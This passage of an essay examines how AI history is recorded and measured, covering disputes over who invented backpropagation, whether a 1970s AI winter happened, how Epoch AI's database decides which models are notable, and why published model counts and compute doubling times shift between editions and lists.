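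Schmidhuber also claimed that a 2022 design by LeCun for learning by prediction was essentially a 1992 system of his own. LeCun mocked this kind of argument in a reply reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*. He joked that he had invented everything, because he had written down *f*(*x*) = 0 at school and every theory is a special case of that equation. In remarks reported by Analytics India Magazine, he said more seriously that the difficult part is often turning an idea into something that works.

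LeCun's standard has a weakness too, since it rewards whoever is working in the field when computers become cheap enough. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, dates the first concrete algorithms for self-improving AI to his own diploma thesis, written when computing cost about a hundred million times as much as it does now. Nobody could have done much with those algorithms then. A timeline's compiler can be fair to both sides by stating which kind of first an entry records.

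### When several people find the same thing

Rumelhart took the priority dispute calmly. In a 1995 interview that Liu quotes, he counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries of backpropagation.

In 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that "multiples", discoveries that two or more people make independently, are the usual pattern in science. Researchers with the same knowledge and the same open problems tend to reach the same answers. Merton thought that many discoveries that seemed to have been made only once were multiples too, because others had been working toward the same result and stopped when they saw it in print.

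Backpropagation fits this well in one respect, since Kelley, Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart reached it, or came close, while working on different problems. Liu thinks control theory leads almost inevitably to the method. But several able people who needed it didn't find it. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the early 1960s trying to train networks with two layers, and Widrow later said they would have given their eye teeth for something like backpropagation. They were using units that jumped from 0 to 1. Even when shared knowledge makes a discovery likely, a shared assumption like this one can delay it by decades.

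When several people make a discovery independently, a timeline entry with one name and one date records only one of those discoveries. "1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams invent backpropagation" is wrong. "1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation, which Linnainmaa had described in 1970" is longer, but both Schmidhuber and Hinton could accept it. Equally careful wording would help in recent disputes over discoveries made with AI.

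Multiples also change what we can infer from a discovery's date about the pace of progress. The date depends heavily on one person's life and luck if only that person could have made the discovery, but if several people were close, the field would probably have had it at about the same time even without the person who got there first. Without AlexNet, DanNet would still have won its four contests and the speech laboratories would still have changed their methods, so deep learning would probably have spread, though perhaps more slowly in computer vision.

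### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

A period label such as "AI winter", a time of falling funding and interest, is a claim about a whole field over many years. The standard account has two AI winters. The first supposedly ran from 1974 to 1980, after the critical Lighthill report in Britain and cuts in American military funding. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* calls the slump of the late 1980s the second.

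The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first AI winter in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, December 2023). He cites the membership of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age, and rose steadily through the 1970s.

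Haigh accepts that money became harder to get in some places, but he doubts the usual explanation. The research council that commissioned the Lighthill report wanted grounds for cutting off funding to one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and Haigh finds it unclear whether the report caused any wider collapse. In the United States, Congress barred the military research agency ARPA in 1973 from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Congress was concerned about military influence on universities, not disappointed with AI. The change hurt a few famous laboratories most, such as those at MIT and Stanford. Their researchers were also the people most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, so the period came to be remembered as a bad one for the whole field.

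This is strong evidence that the AI community did not shrink. It is weaker evidence about funding, because Haigh gives no spending totals and someone could join SIGART out of curiosity without having a research post. "Funding fell at the leading American laboratories after 1973" is a safer timeline entry than "first AI winter begins", and it is consistent with the growth elsewhere.

Haigh does accept the later AI winter. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he traces it to the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain, and by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

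Even during this winter, AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Elsewhere, some of the apparent decline came from researchers renaming their work. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale had described a disaster in which researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, a scenario some people were already calling the "AI Winter". Work on neural networks did continue under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" miss it.

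The end of the winter is as uncertain as the start of deep learning. The Wikipedia article that Haigh criticises put the end in 1993, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades. In 2010, when Cireşan's network set its record on MNIST, books used the phrase less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling.

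## Model databases and the yearly counts drawn from them

Haigh could use SIGART's membership roll to test the story of a 1970s AI winter because membership was unambiguous. Model databases are meant to provide a similar list of AI systems.

The best-known model database belongs to Epoch AI and grew out of the dataset behind Sevilla and colleagues' paper on the three eras of machine learning. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) uses it for its annual report, the AI Index. Each spring, journalists and ministries quote the Index's counts of "notable" models by country. Epoch AI's rules leave less to personal judgment than the choices behind a written timeline. But its staff have changed the rules, and they keep adding models to past years. As a result, China's published count doubled between two editions of the Index, even though the later edition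 itself shows the count falling.

### How a model gets in

Epoch AI's staff look for models in literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers, the bibliographies of notable papers and other people's datasets, and they take suggestions. To find new releases, they follow the news, the leading laboratories and benchmark results, and run an automated web search every week. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an older Epoch AI manual with edits up to February 2024, credits a table by Alan Thompson as the source of some entries. A model that appears in both Thompson's timeline and the database may therefore be in the database because he listed it.

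Every model has to pass three tests. Reliable documents must show that it existed and had something to do with machine learning, it must include a part that learns, and somebody must actually have trained it. Epoch AI gives four worked cases:

| Case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari video games | In | Well documented, over 5,000 citations, best of its kind at the time |
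| SNARC, an early machine that learned with artificial neurons | In | Has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm it, and it was among the first of its kind |
| A thesis on the theory of such machines | Out | Historically significant, but reports no trained model |
| *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper on how results change with a model's size | Out | Small models, few citations, no attempt at a record |

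The database lists trained models, not theories or methods. It therefore includes SNARC, the machine Marvin Minsky built, but excludes his theoretical thesis and the backpropagation method.

### What makes a model notable

Most of the counts that people quote leave out the board-games paper, but for a different reason from Minsky's thesis. The paper's models exist, but those counts cover only notable models, and these aren't notable. A model is notable if it meets any one of six criteria. The right-hand column below follows from how each criterion works and does not come from Epoch AI.

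| Criterion | Test | When a new model can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Best existing model for "a task of genuine interest" | As soon as someone compares results |
| Training cost | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater | As soon as someone estimates the cost |
| Use | Over a million users a month | Within days or months |
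| Citations | Over 5,000 | Usually after years |
| Historical significance | A significant advance, even if other methods worked better | Usually after years, once other authors have discussed it |
| Staff discretion | As notable as models that meet another criterion | Whenever staff decide |

To decide whether a model was the state of the art, staff normally look for the top score on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue that presents it as a key result. A model can qualify easily by the last route, because any new benchmark has a leader from the day it appears, even if only three models have been tested on it. The main safeguard against listing every such leader is the requirement of "a task of genuine interest", which is a matter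 of judgment.

Staff can also do without a benchmark if they have other convincing evidence, such as a good study of users' preferences. They accept GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, because its developers compared it with other models on a weather database, even though the database had not been set up as a benchmark.

Staff discretion covers cases that the other criteria miss. A model might be the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance without having the highest score. Epoch AI has a column for the criteria each model meets, but staff discretion isn't among the five possible values it lists, so someone who wanted to recount without the discretionary choices would have trouble finding them.

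### What the table holds

In late 2026 the database held 3,731 models, of which 1,128 were notable. Training compute, which most research on the data depends on, was available for 1,429 models (38%). Only 225 models (6%) had an estimate of training cost, although cost is one way a model can qualify as notable.

The 2,603 models without notable status are not a sample of any particular population. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), some are in the database because staff came across them while studying other questions, such as algorithmic progress or the use of AI in biology. A chart of all the models by year would therefore partly reflect what Epoch AI had been researching.

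Coverage also thins quickly going back in time. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. For the early period staff relied on textbooks and reviews and made no systematic search, so those rows are close to a written timeline in table form. Coverage is uneven after 2010 too. The database has 131 language models from 2010 to 2018 and 1,801 from 2018 onwards, nearly fourteen times as many. Much of that growth is real, but some of it reflects less thorough coverage of the earlier period, by Epoch AI's own assessment.

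### Rules that moved

In its old guide, Epoch AI set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion. The threshold is now 5,000, but in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as 1,000 on its data download page. That page also had a cost criterion of one million dollars, without the clause that raises that minimum as the cost of the most expensive model rises.

"Frontier model" also has two definitions. Epoch AI defines it on the download page and in the overview as a model in the top ten by training compute when it came out, but the guide to the columns requires a place in the top five. The table marks 138 models as frontier, and readers would have to rank the models themselves to find out which rule was used.

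Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't resolve these contradictions. It has three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and none mentions the citation or cost threshold. The May entry records that staff "clarified" the frontier rule, but not what they changed. The most likely explanation is that staff update some pages and forget others. In June 2026, for example, the overview still described the database as having over two thousand models, while the page of inclusion rules gave 3,545.

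These lapses are small, and the resource is free and far better documented than any written timeline. But they matter to anyone repeating a calculation, because the label "notable" in a table downloaded today may have a different meaning than it did in 2024. It is safest to keep a dated copy of the data along with the rules that applied on that date.

### Why a threshold favours some years over others

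If a paper collects 1,000 citations a year, its model would have become notable after one year under the old rule but needs five under the new one. In a table downloaded in early 2026, such a model from 2020 would count, while an equally influential one from 2023 would not. A few papers collect citations quickly enough for this not to matter. The paper on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, already has more than 16,900. If a company publishes no paper on a model, the model can't qualify through citations.

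A script refreshes the citation counts on the first of each month, so an old model can cross the threshold long after people have stopped using it. Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes staff adding entries almost daily, including older models newly identified as notable.

Epoch AI gives no reason for raising the threshold, but the growth in AI publishing would be a good one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of AI papers in computer science at about 102,000 for 2013 and 242,000 for 2023. More papers produce more citations, so 1,000 citations had become easier to reach.

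A fixed cost threshold has the opposite bias. Developers have spent more and more on training, so a $1 million threshold that excluded nearly everything in 2012 excludes much less now. Training compute grew roughly a hundred million-fold between AlexNet, which took about 470 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations), and Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which took about 50 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

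The 1% clause corrects for this once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2 70B cost $1.10 million to train and gives cost as one of the reasons it is notable. Once any model has cost more than $110 million, a new model that costs the same as Llama 2 70B no longer qualifies on cost alone.

The comparison is with the most expensive model "trained to date", which could mean as of the candidate model's release or as of today. If it means today, old models lose this route to notability whenever a developer spends a record sum. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI claims accuracy only within a factor of three even for compute figures it labels "confident", so a model near the threshold could fall on either side.

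The two biases could distort comparisons between universities and companies, because academic models often depend on citations, while company models can qualify at once through money and users. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported no academic models for 2024 but warned readers not to take the zero literally, since academic papers often need years to gain recognition. By that reasoning, industry's share, which was over 90% for both 2024 and 2025, should fall when those years are recounted. But in 2023, the only year that allows a check, industry's share rose slightly, from 57% in the 2024 edition to about 60% a year later. So the move from universities to companies looks real, even if 90% is somewhat too high.

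Counting models by training compute avoids judgments about notability. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) listed models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They confirmed 81 and found another 86 that might qualify but couldn't be confirmed from the available details. By late 2026 the database had 521 confirmed or possible models above the threshold, about three times the 167 it had in April 2024. Two people with full information would produce the same list, which isn't true of notable models, but full information is rarely available. A fixed compute threshold also favours recent years, as a fixed price threshold does.

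### The same years in three editions

Stanford HAI took its 2025 figures from a snapshot of the database, a copy as it stood on one day, dated 17 March 2025. The figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) come from a snapshot of 12 February 2026. In both editions a footnote warns that the yearly totals may not match those published the year before. They don't:

| Models released in | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
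|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | – | 168 | 166 |
| 2018 | – | 51 | 37 |
| 2019–2020 | – | 126 | 118 |
| 2021 | – | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

These are totals for all countries. The 2023 figure in the 2024 edition is the sum of Stanford HAI's counts for each sector.

The totals for 2021 to 2024 all rose between the last two editions, and the 2024 total rose most. This pattern is typical of reporting lag, the delay between a model's release and its entry in the database. Epoch AI aims to list the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Sometimes a model is in the database before the information that qualifies it as notable. Staff often add an estimate of training compute later, and a model can't meet the cost criterion until someone has worked out its cost.

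Even careful analysts can mistake lag for a trend. In the 2025 edition, the total fell from 105 for 2023 to 61 for 2024, a drop of 42%. Stanford HAI said the cause was hard to pinpoint but suggested larger training runs, more complex technology and the growing difficulty of finding new approaches. A year later, the totals for those two years were 119 and 98, a drop of 18%. More than half of the decline that those explanations were meant to account for had disappeared.

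In both 2024 and 2025, HAI described the data as incomplete but able to "reveal trends in relative terms". That would be true if the missing models were spread evenly over the years, but they are concentrated in the latest year, the one readers most want to compare.

### Did China's output double?

For 2024, the 2025 edition listed 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from France. For 2025, the 2026 edition listed 50 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared the two editions and reported that China's count had doubled from 15 while America's "grew more modestly". A summary from Fudan University had also compared figures from different editions, setting 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023 against 40 and 15 for 2024.

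The 2026 edition rules out a doubling of the Chinese count in 2025, because Stanford HAI states in it that the number of new models declined that year "across all major geographic areas". A chart in the report plots the revised 2024 counts without printing the numbers. If the 2025 counts of 50 for the United States and 30 for China were declines, the 2024 counts had reached at least 51 and 31 by February 2026. The Chinese count for 2024 therefore doubled through revisions made after the year had ended.

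The total of 98 models for 2024 sets a maximum too. With at least 31 Chinese models, no more than 67 could be American, and with at least 51 American models, no more than 47 could be Chinese, unless a good many were joint work. This allows a rough estimate of how much the first count had captured:

| Models from 2024 | First count | Revised count | Share found the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 51–67 | 60–78% |
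| China | 15 | 31–47 | 32–48% |
| All countries | 61 | 98 | 62% |

The first count therefore missed more than half of the Chinese models that the database would list eleven months later, but no more than about 40% of the American ones. HAI had warned in the 2025 edition that Epoch AI might overlook countries that receive less coverage. Epoch AI had encountered the same problem in its study of Chinese training compute.

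The 2025 counts for the United States and China later rose by about a sixth. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web page for the same chapter, lists 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones. HAI doesn't explain the difference. Because both counts rose by a similar proportion, the ratio hardly changed, from 1.67 American models for every Chinese one in the report to 1.69 on the web page.

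The new figures also cast doubt on the universal decline. If the revised counts for 2024 were near their minimum, 59 and 35 would be increases of 16% and 13%. If they were near their maximum, output fell in both countries. The published numbers are consistent with either possibility, but China's output doesn't double under any combination of them.

### Lag, new rules and real change

The journalists' method is fairer in one way than comparing an old year, whose count has had time to grow, with a new one. The figures of 15 and 30 are both first counts, made within three months of the end of the year. If Epoch AI's staff always found the same share of models by early spring, a doubled first count would mean that the number of models had doubled.

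They don't find the same share, however. The first count for 2023 was 85% of the figure a year later, but the first count for 2024 was only 62%. The baseline for China's doubling was unusually incomplete. (The 2026 snapshot also came about a month earlier in the year than the 2025 one, which should have made the count for 2025 lower, not higher.)

The totals allow a rough division of the apparent rise between editions, from 61 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025:

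| Part of the change | Models |
|---|---|
| Late additions to 2024, at the rate seen for 2023 | +11 |
| Further additions to 2024, from longer lag or new rules | +26 |
| Change from 2024 to 2025 within the 2026 edition | −3 |
| Apparent change between editions | +34 |

The figure of 11 assumes that the count for 2024 would normally have grown by 18% in its first year, as the count for 2023 did. Some of the 2023 growth may have come from a planned expansion rather than lag, because Epoch AI was planning in late 2023 to add a thousand more systems.

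New rules could have produced some of the other 26. The cost criterion admits recent, expensive models that have no paper and no benchmark record. The old guide doesn't include this criterion, but without knowing when it was introduced, we can't tell whether it was already in force when HAI took its 2025 snapshot. If it was, these models were just added to the database late.

The counts for older years are better evidence that lag was not the only cause, since late discoveries can only add models. Between the two snapshots, the total for 2014 to 2020 fell from 345 to 321, and the count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37. Google's total for 2014–2024 also fell, from 187 in one HAI edition to 179 in the next. The second figure is the 191 models that HAI credited to Google for 2014–2025, minus the 12 from 2025.

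A higher citation threshold would have this effect. A 2018 paper with 3,000 citations would have made its model notable under the old rule but not under the new one. The threshold is only the most likely cause, because corrected dates or a general cleanup could also remove models. A higher threshold can't explain the rise in 2024, because it wouldn't add models, and few papers from 2024 would have had 1,000 citations by March 2025 anyway.

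The change of −3 is the only part that compares two years under the same rules on the same day, but it compares a second count for 2024 with a first count for 2025. If both counts now grow as the 2023 count did at the same ages, by 18% in the first year and 13% in the second, the 2027 edition will have 112 models for 2025 and 111 for 2024. If the 2025 count instead grows as much as the 2024 count did, it will reach about 153. The safest reading is that the number of notable models was level or rising in 2025, and that the decline HAI reported was mostly or entirely due to lag.

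### Which country and which company

HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution there. AlphaGo, whose 2016 paper had authors in London and California, would count once for Britain and once for the United States.

In the 2024 edition, the ten countries on HAI's chart have 109 credits between them for 2023, but the sector counts give only 89 models. At least 20 of the credits must therefore be for models already credited to another country, and a country's share of the credits isn't its share of the models. For 2024, the 2025 edition has 62 credits for 61 models. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of models in the data made jointly by companies and universities fell from 21 to five, and such projects are an obvious source of authors in several countries.

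In its own database, Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that developed the model and marks organisations that belong to several countries as "Multinational". This method works for products without a paper or a list of authors, to which HAI's rule can't be applied. The two rules can produce different results for any company with laboratories abroad.

Google DeepMind is the most important case. Epoch AI treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as three organisations, while HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google in its company tallies. By HAI's count, Google released 12 notable models in 2025, second to OpenAI's 19, and Britain had one. At most one of Google's 12 can therefore have counted for Britain, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If every model had been assigned to countries by its authors' affiliations, the British figure would almost certainly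 have been higher.

South Korea's count changed because its government complained. The country had no notable models in the 2024 edition, a result that The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) called humiliating. It had one in the 2025 edition, which tied it for fourth place with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Digital Today (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026, the day after the new edition came out, the science ministry welcomed a count of five and a rise to third place. By 23 April the ministry had found omissions, asked for a further check and announced that HAI would raise the count to eight.

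Digital Today lists the eight Korean models. Four are from LG, which already had four in the 2026 edition, and the others are from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. Five of the eight came from a government project to develop Korean foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) notes that every participant in the project now has a model on the list.

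Nothing suggests that the added models should have been left out. HAI had invited readers to report missing models, and the ministry did so. But the correction raised South Korea's count by 60%, compared with increases of 18% for the United States and 17% for China on HAI's web page. The government that reported the missing models also had a stake in the result. France and Canada, with one model each for 2025, might also gain from reporting missing models.

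## Growth rates fitted to lists of milestone models

The yearly count of models changes whenever Epoch AI's staff add or remove one, but a growth rate fitted to their list depends more on which models they include than on how many. If staff missed half the small models in every year, a line fitted to the training compute of the rest would be too high but have the right slope. If they missed small models only in the early years, the line would start too high and rise too slowly. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers fitted lines to three lists of well-known AI systems and got doubling times for training compute ranging from 3.4 months to more than two years.

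### From a list to a doubling time

By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute grew about a billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. On an ordinary chart, nearly all the earlier points would lie flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of compute against the date, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line:

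log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *bt*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP and *t* is the publication date in years. Researchers choose the *a* and *b* that give the smallest total when they square the vertical distance from each point to the line and add up the results. The slope *b* is the number of factors of ten that compute gains each year, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year, and:

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ *b* ≈ 3.61 ÷ *b*

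A slope of 1 means tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | about 1,500× |
| 2 years | 1.4× | 5.7× |

The first two doubling times differ by little more than two months, but after five years the totals differ by a factor of about 140. The first of the three studies originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quoted before the publisher changed it to 3.4. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.5 months implies growth of about 145,000 times, compared with about 205,000 times for 3.4 months.

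### Three lists, three answers

That first study was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They used 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Each had to be fairly well known, have used a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail to estimate that compute. They found that compute doubled every 3.4 months.

The second condition excluded some of the most influential work of the period. Amodei and Hernandez listed the Transformer, generative adversarial networks and word2vec separately, as important results that needed only modest compute. All three are among the few events that appear in several written timelines. The Transformer used slightly less compute in 2017 than the image-recognition network VGG had used in 2014, so including it would have made the fitted line less steep.

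They didn't apply the condition consistently, though. Their chart includes DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari games, which used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet. A low point early in the period makes the fitted line steeper, as does a high point near the end, such as AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI published enough detail to refit 12 of the 15 points. Eleven have worked estimates, and AlphaGo Zero's figure follows from the statement that it took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. With each system's publication date, the fit gives:

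| Points in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.3 months | 12.6× |
| Without DQN | 3.6 months | 9.8× |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 months | 9.6× |
| Without either | 4.2 months | 7.4× |

Compute grew very fast on any of these lines, but two of the 12 points account for a good part of the headline rate.

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's list. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020 and argued that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI's study came out. His most striking comparison was between AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of 2017, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest of 2020. GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest run of May 2020 would have taken about 600 times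 as much. (That exaggerates the shortfall, because AlphaGo Zero was itself about ten times above the line through the 12 points.)

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues compiled a list of 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to early 2022. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the trend line 1,000 times to random resamples of the list, multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. For the period since 2010, 95% of the resulting doubling times fell between 5.0 and 6.2 months.

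OpenAI had already found the slow early trend when it extended its own data back to 1959. The doubling time was about two years up to 2012, and there was little sign of the AI winters. That fits Haigh's doubts about the first winter, but it is weak evidence about the second, because the data leave out expert systems, which had no training runs to measure.

### Why the answers differ

It would be natural to put the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months down to the length of the lists. Sevilla and colleagues checked by limiting theirs to the period of the 2018 study, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. They had 31 systems for those years, twice as many as OpenAI, and the doubling time came out at 3.7 months. So the extra systems made little difference, and the extra years made a large one. (Their text puts AlphaZero in December 2018, but their table has the correct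 year.)

They saw two ways to explain this. There may be a single trend that slowed after 2017. Or a second trend may have split off in late 2015, when large companies began to train a few systems, starting with AlphaGo, on far more compute than anyone else used. In that case, OpenAI's line rose so steeply because it ran from ordinary models in 2012 to unusually large ones in 2017. Their doubling times, in months, are:

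| Period | All models | Regular-scale models | Large-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from late 2015) |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from late 2015) |

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation. Regular-scale models grew at about the same rate before and after AlphaZero, whereas Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend stopped holding after 2017. They also thought a sharp change in funding set the large systems apart. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

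The table only partly supports them. Splitting the models into two groups moves the slowdown into the large-scale group, whose doubling time nearly tripled. The later doubling time for that group is uncertain (95% interval: 5.4 to 14.6 months), but even the low end is longer than the high end of the early interval (2.1 to 3.5 months).

In the first column, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 months in the second, yet every 5.7 months over the two together. The combined rate can be slower than both because the fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, some twenty times lower. Developers didn't cut their compute twentyfold in December 2017. The list has 62 systems for the four years after AlphaZero, twice as many as for the five years before, and many of them were small. Some of the apparent slowdown therefore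 comes from the choice of systems.

### Choices made by eye

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they first picked out the large-scale systems from the chart by intuition, then looked for a numerical rule that would select the same ones. The rule uses a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations the logarithm of a system's compute lies above or below the average for systems published around the same time. Systems with a score of 0.76 or more counted as large-scale. They used the same method to drop systems with unusually little compute, those more than two standard deviations below the average. The dropped systems often came from new areas of research such as poker and hide-and-seek.

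For systems from 2020 onwards, they also chose subjectively instead of using their usual tests of importance, which recent work takes time to meet. Those choices affect the end of the fitted line, where each point has the most influence on the slope.

By their own account, 13 systems could reasonably go in either group, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and the poker program Libratus. They therefore tried lower thresholds for the years 2016 to 2022:

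| Threshold | Large-scale systems | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

Moving the boundary between the two groups hardly affects the results. The decision to split the systems into two groups, which the test leaves unchanged, matters more. A single trend line fitted to all the systems from 2016 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, and the date explains only a third of the variation in compute.

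The results also vary by field. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6.0 months for vision. For games the central estimate is 4.5 months, but the 13 systems are so scattered that the data can't rule out a decline.

### Two AlphaGo versions that bend the line

AlphaGo Zero made OpenAI's trend line steeper because it came near the end of the data. In a study that starts in 2016, it comes near the beginning and makes the line flatter.

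Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line only to record-setters, systems that used more compute than any before them, and found that the growth rate depended on whether they included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. They write that compute doubled about once a year from late 2015 with the two systems included, and about as fast as before without them. Their table shows a much smaller effect, with a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two systems and 7.5 months without. In yearly terms, the text implies growth of 2× with them, and the table implies 2.7× with them and 3.0× without. Growth is slower with the two systems in both cases, but anyone who quotes the size of the effect has to choose between the text and the table.

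Removing the two AlphaGo versions also changes which other systems count as record-setters. The table has seven record-setters with them and nine without, because later systems that fell short of AlphaGo Zero then set records.

Epoch AI faced the same problem in May 2024. It found that the compute of frontier models had grown 3.3× a year since 2018 with the two versions included and 4.2× without them. It preferred to leave them out because they play games and most of their compute went to simulating games to produce training data. The reason is sensible, but it would apply to other game-playing systems too.

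The estimates have also changed. OpenAI's ratio of 300,000 puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A later Epoch AI table, which runs to September 2025, lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times lower. The difference may be because the new figure leaves out the simulated games.

If the lower figure is right, Lyzhov's comparison no longer works. The largest training run before 2018 would then be Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Less than four years later, GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute, which is a doubling about every eight months. Growth would still be slower than OpenAI's trend, but far from stalled.

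### The current estimate

For its May 2024 study, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. It fitted lines to several subsets:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Frontier models: top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Large-scale models, by the 2022 rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× |
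| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× |
| Top ten language models by compute | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× |
| OpenAI's main GPT models | Five models | 10.9× |

The second and third rows are both attempts to measure compute growth among the largest models, using the same data and years. Over five years, growth of 5.3× a year multiplies compute by about 4,200, and growth of 3.7× a year multiplies it by about 700. The number of models in the top group matters far less. Epoch AI tried every size from the top five to the top 20 and got between 5.15× and 5.44× a year.

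Language models grew so quickly until about 2020 because they started small and their developers were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. After that, the models could grow only as fast as the frontier. A short list of models can establish little about the growth rate, and the 90% confidence interval in the GPT row runs from 4× to 63×.

Epoch AI settled on a growth rate of 4–5× a year for training compute and tested it by projecting forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. At 4× a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2 × 10²⁵. This was a weak test, because the data behind the 4–5× figure already included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Projections at those rates range from 8 × 10²⁴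 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes GPT-4 but spans a factor of nearly nine.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest by compute when published. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year, which compounds to between about 1,000× and 7,800× over five years. The estimate is close to the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for 2010 to 2022, although the two share few models.

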